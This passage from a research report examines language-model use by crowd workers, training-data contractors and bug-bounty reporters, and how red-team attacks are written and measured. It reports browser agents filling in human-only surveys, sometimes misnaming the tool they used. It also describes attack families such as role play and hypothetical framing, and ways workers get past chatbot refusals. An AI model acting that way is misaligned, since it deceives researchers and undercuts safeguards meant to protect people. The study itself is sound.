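Most people who collect data rely on their own reading to spot answers written by language models. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mainly specialists in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 had noticed answers that they attributed to language models. This is a share of researchers, so it can't be compared with estimates of how many workers use the models. Researchers who had noticed such answers may also have been more likely to respond. Still, 58 of the 100 had used crowds to evaluate the output of models, which is closer to rating harm than most of the work in the other studies.

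Among the 44, the most common signs were a style that sounded like AI and unusually fast completion, each named by 28 people. Fourteen had noticed similar answers from several workers, and only five had used an automated detector. Seventeen had rejected submissions, 17 had blocked workers and 13 had taken no action against anyone. Nearly all had expected the problem before collecting data. Of the ten who still took no precautions, half didn't know what to do.

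Readers can notice patterns across answers that a detector, which examines one text at a time, would miss. In *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2025) identified 49 suspicious answers in two Prolific surveys because respondents in different countries told almost the same story in the same order. A commercial detector rated 38 of the answers as entirely AI-generated, four as partly AI-generated and seven as entirely human. The researchers still considered all 49 suspicious. They may be right about the seven, but nobody knows how those answers were written. The researchers ran the detector only on the suspicious answers, so we also don't know how many others it would have flagged.

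### The drone survey of 2025

In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin combined most of these methods. In July and August 2025, they paid 250 people in the United States to take a survey about drones and privacy. Everyone had an approval rate above 98 percent on their platform. On Prolific, 50 people took a five-minute version, 50 took a ten-minute version, and 50 took the five-minute version after a page that asked them not to use AI. On Mechanical Turk, 49 took the five-minute version and 51 took a version that blocked copying and pasting.

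The researchers didn't know who had used a model, so they read all the answers and logs and chose a few rules that covered everyone they suspected. The rules flagged a respondent for copying text from the survey and pasting at least ten words from elsewhere, for pasting at least once per open question, or for admitting AI use. One respondent had pasted the words "Ask ChatGPT," a label from the chatbot's interface, and deleted them before submitting.

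These rules flagged 8 percent of the people who took the short version on Prolific and 83.7 percent of those who took it on Mechanical Turk. They flagged one person who took the longer version and nobody in the group that was asked to avoid AI. With 50 people per group, chance could easily explain the differences within Prolific, though not the gap between the platforms. Ordinary workers using a chatbot may not account for all of the Mechanical Turk figure. About 41 percent of respondents there shared closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together or that one person was using several accounts.

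Blocking pasting removed the researchers' main evidence of model use. From other signs, they estimated that at least 27.5 percent of the respondents who could not paste had used a model. The fall from 83.7 percent therefore partly reflects weaker detection. The script recorded no keystroke data for 13.7 percent of respondents, some of whom seem to have disabled it, and 29 percent gave irrelevant or one-word answers.

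Xu and Malkin then compared other signals with their rules, leaving out the group that couldn't paste:

- On Prolific, nobody admitted using AI. On Mechanical Turk, 39 percent did, and the pasting rules had already flagged nearly all of them. Some may have been clicking at random.
- Two people who read the answers agreed fairly well on which ones looked AI-written (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72). The rules had flagged 80 percent of the respondents they suspected. They also accepted 11 respondents whom the rules had flagged.
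- Asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged respondents named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci. Only one of the other 153 did. Asked for the shape of a red ball, flagged respondents tended to write "sphere" and the others "round."
- Frequent switching between browser tabs classified 80 percent of respondents correctly. That is hardly useful, because flagging nobody would have been right for 77 percent.
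- Flagged respondents took longer, with a median of about ten minutes against six, although this difference was not statistically significant. The 28 researchers who treat fast work as a sign of AI use may be catching careless people instead.

In these comparisons, the study doesn't separate differences between flagged and unflagged respondents from differences between the two platforms. Of the 46 flagged respondents, 41 came from Mechanical Turk, compared with only eight of the other 153. Flagged respondents did worse on a comprehension question that current chatbots answer easily, with 67 percent correct against 91 percent. They may have used a chatbot for the open questions and clicked through the rest, but careless workers without a chatbot would produce the same result.

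In February 2026, Xu and Malkin also gave the survey to three AI agents that operate a web browser, made by Google, Anthropic and Perplexity. They ran each agent 90 times, varying the survey version and the instructions. Google's Gemini refused every time because the consent form indicated that the survey was for people. Anthropic's Claude completed 35 runs but none of the 30 in which the survey asked respondents not to use AI. Perplexity's agent completed 28, including seven of those 30.

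Surprisingly, the agents usually disclosed AI use when the survey asked about it. Perplexity did so in 27 of its 28 completed runs and Claude in 34 of 35, though each once named ChatGPT as the tool. The way they entered text also left traces. Perplexity pasted its answers, which the rules would catch, while Claude filled in text without producing the usual keyboard events. These were commercial products with default settings, and a worker could write more detailed instructions telling an agent to lie.

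### From the flagged share to the true share

Every detection method misses some users and flags some innocent people, so the share it flags isn't the share of workers who use a model. Researchers can correct for this if they know the error rates. The formula for a judge's errors in rating attacks works here too, with π as the true share of users, TPR as the share of users that the detector catches, and FPR as the share of non-users that it wrongly flags. The flagged share *f* is, on average,

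*f* = TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π).

Subtracting FPR from both sides gives *f* − FPR = π × (TPR − FPR), and therefore

π = (*f* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Suppose a buyer has 1,000 workers, of whom 100 use a chatbot, and a detector that catches 80 percent of chatbot users and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other workers. It flags 80 chatbot users and 45 others, or 12.5 percent of all workers. The correction gives (12.5 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 10 percent, which is the true share of chatbot users. But 36 percent of the flagged workers did not use a chatbot. If half of the workers used one, the same detector would flag 400 chatbot users and 25 others, so only about 6 percent of the flagged workers would be flagged wrongly.

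A detector can be accurate enough to estimate how common model use is but not accurate enough to decide whom to dismiss. The risk to innocent workers is greatest where model use is rare, which may well be where a buyer has chosen its workers most carefully.

A detector's advertised accuracy also depends on how many of the answers it was tested on were AI-written. Prolific reports that its check for AI-written text is right 98.7 percent of the time when it flags an answer, and that it wrongly flags 0.6 percent of authentic answers. If both figures come from the same test, at least 31 percent of the answers in that test must have been AI-written. In a batch where 1 percent of the answers are AI-written, a detector with the same false-positive rate would be right about at most 63 percent of the answers it flags.

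Zhang, Walatka and colleagues also tested people in person, so the correction can be tried on their data. Five of the 211 people tested in person failed, a false-positive rate of 2.4 percent. On Prolific, 12 of 200 respondents failed, or 6 percent. With a catch rate of 100 percent, the corrected share of agents is 3.7 percent on Prolific and 39.5 percent on Mechanical Turk. The catch rate is uncertain, however, because the tests caught only 67 percent of runs when a person helped ChatGPT's agent through the survey. At that rate, the Prolific figure would be 5.6 percent. It could also be close to zero, since the difference between the Prolific and in-person failure rates isn't statistically significant.

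The correction goes wrong when researchers take an error rate from one kind of text and apply it to another. In *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025) asked OpenAI models whether survey answers were AI-generated. Four of the surveys were from 2021, when the true share must have been about zero, so every flag was an error. GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged 6 percent of these answers on average, with a range of 1 to 14 percent across surveys. The larger GPT-4 wrongly flagged 42 percent.

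GPT-3.5 flagged 31 percent of the answers in three surveys from 2023 and 2024 as AI-written. After correcting for human answers flagged by mistake, the share is 26 percent if GPT-3.5 caught every AI answer, and higher if it missed some. In one of these surveys, GPT-3.5 flagged 49 percent of the answers and GPT-4 flagged 32 percent. GPT-4 had flagged more than that, on average, in answers from before ChatGPT existed, so the same correction gives an impossible negative share. The increase since 2021 is probably real, but these results don't show how large it is.

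### Short and edited answers

Many attacks are a sentence or two long, and a worker may have used a chatbot only to improve the wording. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, tested detectors under similar conditions, but on survey answers rather than attacks. They took three surveys from before 2020, when respondents had no capable chatbot, and had models polish a person's own answer, write one from the question alone, or fill in the whole survey while imitating a particular respondent.

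The researchers measured each of six detectors by the chance that it gives a random AI response a higher score than a random human one. Random guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. For answers written entirely by a model, the best detector on each survey achieved between 0.81 and 0.93. For polished answers, the best results fell to between 0.64 and 0.74. For agents imitating a respondent, the best results averaged 0.61.

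Detectors with that last score catch very few imitations. The best existing ones caught 12 percent when the researchers allowed them to wrongly flag 5 percent of people, and 4.5 percent when the limit was 1 percent. A new method by Wang and colleagues, which compares all of a respondent's answers, caught 28 and 16 percent at the same false-positive rates. The agents skipped fewer questions than people, stayed slightly closer to the topic, and rarely gave very short answers or varied the length of their answers much.

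With a detector this weak, even the estimate of the overall share is too imprecise to be useful. Among the same 1,000 workers, 100 of whom use language models, a detector with a catch rate of 12 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent flags 12 users and 45 non-users. The correction still gives 10 percent on average, but it divides by the difference between the two rates, which is only 7 percentage points, and this magnifies chance fluctuations about fourteen times. The margin of error is about 21 points in either direction, compared with under 3 points for the detector that catches 80 percent of users.

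Language model use could be even harder to detect in red-team attacks, because attackers often imitate other people. A prompt that poses as a frightened teenager or a lawyer may not sound like its author, whether a person or a model wrote it. The method of Wang and colleagues would also need comparison attacks from several known human attackers who were given the same instructions.

### The estimates side by side

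| Source | Date | Platform | Task | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | June 2023 | Mechanical Turk | Summarizing medical abstracts | Text classifier, checked with keystrokes | 33–46% of 46 summaries |
| Zhang, Katoh and Pei | 2023–2024 | Mechanical Turk, Prolific | Open survey questions | GPT-3.5 as classifier | 31% of answers flagged (6% in 2021) |
| Zhang, Xu and Alvero | Published 2025 | Prolific | Open survey questions | Self-report | 34% of workers |
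| Rilla and colleagues | Published 2025 | Online studies by their lab | Behavioral research | Signs of model use in submissions | Up to 45% of submissions |
| Asher and colleagues | May–July 2025 | Prolific | Behavioral studies | Keystrokes | About 9% of workers |
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | Prolific, Mechanical Turk | Survey on drones | Pasting and self-report | 8% and 84% of workers |
| Velutharambath and colleagues | August 2025–March 2026 | Various | Collecting free text | Survey of researchers | 44 of 100 researchers had noticed model use |
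| Gordon and colleagues | Published 2026 | Ten platforms | Survey | Prolific's agent detector | Agents or bots: 11–16% on Mechanical Turk, at most 1% elsewhere |
| *Hybrid Panels* | Published 2026 | Prolific (Germany) | Any work on Prolific | Self-report | 6% of workers, for generating or choosing answers |
| Sehgal and colleagues | July 2026 | Prolific | Any past study | Direct question; list experiment | 11%; 14% of workers |
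| Sehgal and colleagues | December 2022–February 2026 | Prolific | Over 127,000 studies | Donated ChatGPT histories | 1% of submissions; 68% of workers at least once |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | Published 2026 | Seven platforms | Survey | Five tests for agents | 6% (Prolific) to 41% (Mechanical Turk) failed |

Rilla and colleagues describe submissions with obvious signs of a language model, such as an answer that mentions not experiencing confusion the way humans do. Xu and Malkin understand the study's 45 percent figure as the share of participants who copied or pasted text. If they are right, it is an upper limit on the share who used a language model.

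Platform appears to matter a great deal. Xu and Malkin, Gordon and colleagues, and Zhang, Walatka and colleagues all found several times as many suspicious respondents on Mechanical Turk as on Prolific. The classifiers that Zhang, Katoh and Pei tried don't show a consistent gap. GPT-3.5 flagged a smaller share of answers in the one Prolific survey than in either recent Mechanical Turk survey, but the share GPT-4 flagged in the Prolific survey fell between its shares for the other two. The type of task matters too. Lin's *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) puts reported use at close to one third in crowd work that involves a lot of writing.

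### Red-teaming tasks and chatbot refusals

Like the tasks with high estimates of language model use, red teaming requires writing. One set of conversations for Anthropic could also take a worker up to half an hour, and Sehgal and colleagues found that workers were more likely to use ChatGPT on longer and better-paid tasks. Mechanical Turk, where Anthropic recruited most of its red teamers in 2022, stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, so new buyers have to recruit elsewhere. Many will use contractors, whose workers none of these studies examined. The share of red-teaming submissions that involve language models could plausibly be well above 1 percent, but the evidence doesn't support a more precise figure.

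Chatbot refusals could make crowd workers use language models less for red teaming than for other tasks. Commercial chatbots decline many harmful requests, so a worker who asks for a prompt that will extract hate speech or bomb-making instructions may get a refusal. None of the studies measured how often this happens to crowd workers or what they do next, so the effect on model use can only be inferred.

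The closest evidence comes from Xu and Malkin's experiment with browser agents, in which refusals stopped some of the work. How often this happened depended on the product and the wording of the instruction. Gemini never completed the survey. Claude completed it in five of ten runs when told only to fill it out, and in nine of ten when the instruction added an opinion about new technology. These refusals were about answering in a person's place, and agents might refuse requests for attacks more or less often.

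Refusals would probably deter skilled red teamers less than workers who want to save effort. A skilled red teamer can get a model to do what it was trained to refuse, and can use the same skill on the chatbot that helps with the writing. Workers can also ask for something harmless, such as a translation or a character's backstory, and add the forbidden request themselves, or they can choose a model that refuses less. Some exercises are unlikely to provoke refusals at all, such as getting television spoilers out of another chatbot.

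Language models are less likely to refuse to rate a text's harm than to write a harmful text. If refusals reduce model use in red teaming, they should therefore reduce it more among attackers than among raters. A rating copied from a model is also harder to detect than a copied attack, because it leaves no text for a classifier or a reader to examine.

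## Reports from training-data contractors and bug bounty programs

AI developers get much of their human feedback through contracting firms. The studies of survey platforms didn't cover these firms' workers, and most of the public evidence about them comes from journalists who obtained internal documents or interviewed a few people. That evidence concerns workers who write or rate training data in general, not red teamers in particular. Software bug bounties pay outsiders to find security flaws, a task closer to red teaming, and the maintainers of the software tool curl have published detailed figures from their bounty.

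### Contractors on OpenAI projects

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media article, describes how OpenAI pays contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and help improve the replies. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques several possible replies. One aim is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. This isn't red teaming, because the contractors aren't trying to make the model fail. But judging whether a reply flatters the user is similar to judging whether it is harmful, because the developer is paying for a person's opinion in both cases.

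Eight days later, in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), Cox reported that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI. Cox obtained more internal documents and interviewed three contractors, two of whom said people had been fired for this. One contractor admitted using AI for "a little boost" and shared an apparent termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work. OpenAI declined to comment on the dismissals, according to Slashdot's 2026 summary of the article.

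One contractor told Cox that people used AI, and lost their jobs for it, "all the time." We can't tell from this how common it is. According to one of the documents, a project can include more than ten thousand contractors. Dismissing 50 out of ten thousand would be half of one percent, but someone who heard about every case could honestly say it happened all the time. The number of dismissals also depends on how hard the firm looks for AI use. Even with an exact count, we wouldn't know how many copied ratings ended up in training data, or whether they changed a model.

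Some contractors review the work of others, partly to catch AI use. Their written instructions forbid them to use AI themselves, even for translation or grammar. The instructions also forbid GPTZero and other AI detectors as unreliable, which fits the detectors' poor results on polished survey answers. Instead, reviewers look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of chatbots and very fast work, and are told to judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue.

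Reviewers, however, have no confirmed answers to check their judgments against. Contractors often post a suspicious example in a chat channel and ask whether it is AI. One told Cox that the answer is usually yes, but this is only the opinion of other contractors. The instructions also tell reviewers not to explain to workers why they suspect AI, because an explanation would make AI use easier to hide. This is sensible when the suspicion is correct, but it leaves a wrongly suspected worker unable to respond to the evidence.

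Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that recruits specialists for AI training. A Mercor spokesperson told Cox the company's contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects. The spokesperson also said Mercor invests heavily in detecting misuse and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task. The statement doesn't include the number of removals or Mercor's method for confirming misuse.

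Even a perfectly enforced ban would leave some bad data. A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several AI companies, told Cox that they either rated replies at random or deliberately chose the worst one. Suppose raters choose between two replies, and a conscientious rater picks the better one 80 percent of the time. If a tenth of the raters choose at random, the better reply gets 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 77 percent of the choices. If that tenth deliberately choose the reply they think is worse, they pick the better one only 20 percent of the time, and its overall share falls to 74 percent. If they copy answers from a chatbot that is as accurate as a conscientious rater, the share stays at 80 percent, but the chatbot's mistakes will recur across workers, whereas random errors tend to cancel out.

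The contractor doubted that their sabotage made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. In this example, one saboteur among 300 raters would lower the figure by only 0.2 percentage points. A reviewer looking for signs of a chatbot would probably miss a saboteur, since a deliberately bad choice contains no AI-sounding text.

### Outlier and Scale AI

In mid-2026, two workers told New Scientist that they had used chatbots for AI training tasks. One felt no guilt and said that avoiding detection was easy and only careless users got caught. The other had broken the rules by using AI while working for Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. Outlier then promoted this worker to a job that involved catching others who did the same.

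The former Outlier worker said that management's policy had shifted between mild tolerance and an outright ban. Some workers may not know whether they are breaking the rules when the policy shifts like this. The shifts also make ratings from different months hard to compare.

Outlier monitored its workers with Hubstaff, a program that takes screenshots at random intervals, and the promoted worker searched these for signs of AI. Suppose such a program takes one screenshot at a random moment in every ten minutes, and a worker has a chatbot on screen for 30 seconds of that time. Each screenshot then has a 5 percent chance of showing the chatbot. Over fifty screenshots, or a little more than eight hours of work, the chance that at least one shows it is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent. But a reviewer would have to find that screenshot among the fifty, and a thousand workers would produce 50,000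 in the same time. The reviewer would also have to decide whether the worker was using the chatbot for the task or for something else.

Outlier's freelancers also do red teaming, including tasks in which they try to provoke chatbots into violent, racist or sexually abusive replies. Workers on the platform have used chatbots when this was forbidden, but that doesn't establish that they used them for red teaming.

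Scale AI had similar trouble earlier with Bulba Experts, a program that was supposed to have specialists train Google's AI. Sam Blum reported on it in 2025 for the business magazine Inc., drawing on the company's internal documents. According to Futurism's account of his report, contractors flooded the program with what the documents call spam between March 2023 and April 2024. This included gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes," and in many cases the contractors still got paid. The documents put all of this in one category, so they don't show how much of the spam came from chatbots. Contractors who wrote gibberish by hand might have produced better data with a chatbot's help.

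Business Insider found in June 2025 that Scale AI was keeping lists of its workers in publicly accessible Google documents. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that some lists labeled workers as "cheating" and others named contractors whom the company had "mistakenly banned." Cheating could mean many things besides using a chatbot, but the mistaken bans are direct evidence that this kind of enforcement punishes innocent people.

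New Scientist suggests that low pay and insecure contracts give workers a reason to take shortcuts. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 American data workers published by the Communications Workers of America, found a median wage of $15 an hour, and 87 percent of respondents said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. More than half of the workers given time estimates for their tasks said the estimates were often too short for accurate work. A union that campaigns for these workers helped run the survey, so the respondents may have been unhappier than average. The findings aren't about chatbot use, but workers with too little time and training have an obvious reason to ask a chatbot or guess.

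### curl's paid bug bounty

A bug bounty pays people who report genuine security flaws in software. Like crowdsourced red teaming, it invites outsiders to look for failures so they can be fixed, and anyone with a chatbot can take part. But a bounty hunter is paid only after the software's maintainers accept the report, while Anthropic's crowd workers in 2022 were paid for each finished set of conversations.

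curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated 30 billion installations in phones, cars, games consoles and other devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, launched the current version of its bounty in April 2019 on HackerOne, a platform that hosts such programs. Rewards ranged from about $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one.

Most reports to the curl bug bounty program were worthless even before chatbots became a problem. Of the 477 reports in its first five and a half years, about 15 percent identified vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit, 19 percent identified ordinary bugs, and 65 percent identified neither (Stenberg, 2026, *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, and earlier posts). Stenberg considered this manageable because the worst reports usually took only minutes to dismiss.

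Chatbots made bad reports look much better. In May 2025, someone reported a new way to attack curl through HTTP/3, a protocol for loading web pages. The report included a demonstration and output from a debugger, a tool for examining a program as it runs. But the function that supposedly contained the flaw didn't exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg wasted far too much time on the report, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of a conference talk he gave.

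By July 2025, about 20 percent of that year's reports were obviously what Stenberg called "AI slop," and only about 5 percent had turned out to be real vulnerabilities. Three or four people spent between half an hour and three hours on each report. At three person-hours per report, the team would spend 20 person-hours for each real vulnerability if 15 percent of reports were genuine, and 60 if 5 percent were.

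The obvious slop alone can't explain this decline, because only 5 of every 80 remaining reports, or about 6 percent, were genuine. Stenberg suspects that AI had also misled many of the other reporters, who hid their use of it better. He also suggests that earlier bounty hunters may have already found the easy flaws.

Stenberg tried several ways to discourage bad reports. A form that required people to declare AI use worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Bans and HackerOne's reputation scores had little effect on people who could open a new account the following week. Public ridicule helped somewhat. He decided against charging an entry fee, partly because it would deter some people with genuine findings.

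At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports. The program had paid out more than $100,000 and led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg hoped that ending the rewards would remove the incentive to submit made-up reports, but money probably didn't fully explain them. HackerOne's figures showed no similar rise in reports to other projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails. At Stenberg's talk, someone from a project that had never offered a bounty described a 600 percent increase in such reports.

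### After the payments stopped

In early February, Stenberg thought ending the bounty might not make much difference. Three weeks later, in *curl security moves again* (2026), he wrote that the flood had "dried out substantially." But curl had moved its reporting from HackerOne to the software site GitHub when it ended the payments, and he wondered whether some people hadn't found the new reporting page yet. In March, curl returned to HackerOne without the rewards.

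Reports then arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, but hardly any were slop. In April, Stenberg estimated in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that 15 to 16 percent of the reports identified real vulnerabilities, about the same share as before chatbots, even though almost all of them appeared to involve AI. He judged AI involvement by the reports' wording, length and detail rather than measuring it, but the trend was evidently strong. By autumn he believed that all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI to some extent.

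Ending the payments may have driven away people who would submit anything a chatbot gave them, but it doesn't explain why more people were sending good reports for free. Better models and tools are a more likely reason, especially since maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had seen the same trend. Evidence from 2025 about AI-written reports can therefore be badly out of date a year later.

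Stenberg also noticed very detailed duplicate reports, which he thought people couldn't have produced without AI. Homogenization would produce duplicates like these, but duplicates existed before AI, and Stenberg doesn't say how common they have become.

Stenberg mentions in a post about rewriting curl that the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, almost as many as its paid program had produced in nearly seven years. Most recent vulnerabilities have been of low or medium severity, but one of the 22 that curl prepared to fix in its October release was of high severity. Stenberg (2026) notes in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that curl had published only two others of that severity since 2021.

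Checking these reports became the main difficulty. By May, more than one arrived every day, and Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on them. The maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July so that they could rest. From October 26, they made reports of low and medium severity public, partly so that other people could help assess them. A buyer of red teaming could face the same problem if workers with good chatbots submitted more competent attacks than its reviewers had time to read.

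### Real flaws found with AI

AI tools were already finding real flaws in curl while the slop was at its worst. In August 2025, Google's Big Sleep team, which uses an AI agent to look for vulnerabilities, reported one that curl's maintainers confirmed. It was the first accurate report they had received that seemed to come from AI. Soon afterward, two researchers sent long lists of possible problems they had found with AI tools from ZeroPath and Aisle.

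According to Stenberg's weekly email of October 17, 2025, the lists eventually contained 809 items, and about 15 percent of them (roughly 120) led to fixes. That rate is lower than in the bounty's early years, when about 35 percent of reports identified at least an ordinary bug. Stenberg still welcomed the lists. Obvious false alarms were rare, and even the items he rejected often contained useful observations. A buyer who looked only at the share of accepted submissions would have missed these benefits.

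One AI tool can also miss flaws that another finds. In May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model analyzed curl's code and found one vulnerability that the maintainers accepted. Later that year, AISLE (2026) announced that it had found six, including the oldest issue ever reported in curl. AISLE sells its technology, so it has an interest in publicizing such results. The comparison isn't a fair test of the two systems, but it shows that Mythos's failure to find more flaws was poor evidence that none were left.

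Once a failure is found, someone has to judge how serious it is. A red-teaming buyer can rerun an attack to see whether the target model still gives the same kind of reply, much as curl's maintainers can run a demonstration of a bug, but rerunning the attack doesn't show whether the reply is harmful. Curl's maintainers similarly have to decide whether a bug is also a vulnerability, and AI has been much worse at judging this than at finding bugs.

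Mythos had labeled five findings as confirmed vulnerabilities. The maintainers decided that one was a minor vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms about behavior described in curl's documentation. In November, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that checks important free software, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that 41 identified real problems but only five were vulnerabilities. The maintainers had recently raised their standard for minor vulnerabilities, so they might have accepted a few more earlier in the year. Human researchers also tend to overstate the severity of their findings.

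Three of the other four findings weren't bugs. The fourth had the problem backward, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

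## Experiments on writing attacks with a model's help

By 2026, people using AI were sending curl more and better reports, but curl's records don't show whether the reports had also become more alike. Experiments can test this more directly by giving people a model to write with and comparing the results with unaided work. The model's help could make attacks more effective, more alike, or both. A buyer who tracks only the success rate would not notice attacks becoming more alike.

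Some of the evidence comes from red teaming and some from related work. Participants in some experiments openly used tools that the researchers supplied, while in the others models wrote the attacks without workers. Any conclusion about crowd workers who quietly consult a chatbot is therefore an inference.

### Three ways to measure diversity

The simplest measure of variety is word overlap. Self-BLEU measures how much of each attack's wording also appears in the other attacks. Researchers often subtract it from 1, so that a higher number means more variety. Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Teaming*, calculate Self-BLEU from single words.

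Word overlap can miss a repeated idea. With the chatbot that is supposed to keep a television ending secret, "Can you check my pub quiz about the finale?" and "Please grade this trivia sheet on last night's ending" have no words in common but use the same trick. Prompts that use different tricks can also share most of their words. "Write out the last scene in French" relies on translation, while "Write out the scene after the last" relies on a sequel.

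Text embeddings come closer to capturing meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. The cosine distance between two lists *a* and *b* is

1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

which is 0 when they point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The average distance over all pairs of attacks is the spread of the set. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, compares the spread of a model's attacks before and after training. A retention of 1 means that the spread is unchanged, and 0.75 means that a quarter of it is gone.

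Distances between embeddings also depend on things other than strategy, such as length and topic. In Tava's data, pairs of short attacks were roughly a quarter farther apart than pairs of long ones even before training, so a model can appear to lose variety just by writing longer attacks. Quizzes about two different series may also be farther apart than a quiz and a bet about the same series. Tava reduces the effect of topic by comparing only attacks with the same harmful goal.

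Deng, Kim and colleagues try to isolate what made each successful attack work. For each one, they find the failed attack with the closest embedding and subtract that embedding from the successful attack's. If these differences are far apart, the attacks probably succeeded for different reasons.

Counting attack families comes closest to measuring coverage, but someone has to list the families first. Tava used seven, including role play, claims of authority, and hypothetical framing, which presents a request as fiction or a thought experiment. Software labeled each successful attack with the family whose description had the most similar embedding, and no person checked the labels. An attack that combined two tricks got only one label, and a new trick could easily be assigned to an existing family.

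These measures can disagree. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) describes a training run in which the mix of families became more even. The sum of the squared family shares fell from 0.40 to 0.28, equivalent to a change from 2.5 equally common families to 3.6. But attacks with the same family and goal became more alike, with the average distance between them falling from 0.208 to 0.130. In another run, the spread fell by about half, while a measure based on three-word sequences barely changed because the attacks had shared few such sequences to begin with.

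### Assisted writing before ChatGPT

For *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,931 Mechanical Turk workers to write questions about Wikipedia passages. In most versions of the task, workers earned a bonus for each valid question that a question-answering model got wrong. Like red teaming, the task requires finding inputs that make a model fail, but it isn't red teaming because a wrong answer about a Wikipedia passage is neither harmful nor forbidden.

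The researchers randomly assigned workers to one of twenty versions of the task and collected 2,000 validated questions for each version. In eighteen versions, workers could ask a language model for a suggested question, then accept it, edit it or ignore it. They requested fewer than one suggestion per question on average, so they must have written some questions without one.

Among workers offered a bonus for beating the target model, those without help took a median of 61.5 seconds per question, and 1.9 percent of their questions succeeded. The researchers tried nine versions of an assistant that suggested questions. The success rate rose with all nine, to between 2.3 and 6.3 percent, but workers were slower with six. In six more versions, the assistant also suggested each question's intended answer. Workers were faster with all of these, and between 2.9 and 9.5 percent of their questions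 succeeded.

Bartolo and colleagues report time savings of up to 37 percent and a more than fivefold increase in success. These figures come from different versions, but one version came close to both, with workers taking 44 seconds per question and succeeding 9.5 percent of the time.

Speed and success depended heavily on which questions the assistant suggested. Among workers who had no bonus for beating the model, an assistant that offered its most probable questions first cut the median time from 57 to 38 seconds and left the success rate at 0.6 percent. When the assistant first offered questions that the target model had answered badly, the success rate rose to 4 percent, but workers saved almost no time. An ordinary chatbot is more like the first assistant, because it produces probable text without testing it on the target model.

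Bartolo and colleagues use the share of questions that beat the model as an indirect indicator of diversity, but a single trick that always worked would get a perfect score. A better indicator is how well question-answering models scored after training on each set of 2,000 questions. On the hardest test questions, the model trained on the best assisted set scored up to 6.1 points higher, out of 100, than the model trained on unaided questions. But on a broad group of twelve other question collections, the models trained on all fifteen assisted sets from workers with a bonus averaged 0.4 to 4.3 points lower than the model trained on unaided questions.

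We would expect this result if assistance made the questions harder but less varied, though the questions could also have differed in other ways. The gap narrowed when the researchers added 2,000 ordinary questions to each training set, and two of the fifteen assisted sets then did better than the unaided one.

In an experiment closer to red teaming, the AI safety organization Redwood Research trained a classifier to catch story sentences in which someone gets hurt (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). It then paid contractors to write examples of injuries that the classifier would miss, and used these to improve it.

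Some contractors had a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score. They could click on a word to see replacements from a language model, sorted by how much each would lower the score. The tool cut the average time per successful attack from 20 minutes to 13. Against a classifier that had already learned from earlier attacks, it cut the time from 44 minutes to 26. Contractors also said the work was much more frustrating without it.

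Ziegler and colleagues don't report a diversity measure for these attacks, but they noticed that the attacks varied with who used the tool. Contractors tended to submit attacks with borderline injuries, especially against the tougher classifiers. Members of the research team used the same tool to produce more blatant ones, partly because they had different rules of thumb for finding attacks.

The researchers also had GPT-3 reword the human attacks, much as a worker might ask a chatbot to do today. They started with about 1,500 human examples, 46 percent of which actually described a new injury. GPT-3 turned these into 12,500 paraphrases that the classifier accepted as safe, and 21 percent of those described an injury. The number of real failures therefore rose from roughly 700 to 2,600. But the researchers had told GPT-3 to change the details and keep the key events, so the extra 1,900 mostly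 repeated ideas people had already had.

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. The models they used wrote far worse than current chatbots, so assistance could save more time today. But Redwood's tool and the best versions of the question assistant selected suggestions using the target model's responses, whereas a worker with a separate chatbot has to try the chatbot's suggestions on the target one at a time.

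### Red teamers who edit a model's suggestions

In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) studied 11 people who evaluate and red team generative AI for a living. Participants spent about ten minutes rewriting harmful requests by hand, then ten minutes using menus of risk categories and attack styles. For the last half hour they used a persona-based tool. They described a character, and a language model rewrote a request as that character might phrase it. Participants could then edit the result or ask for more suggestions.

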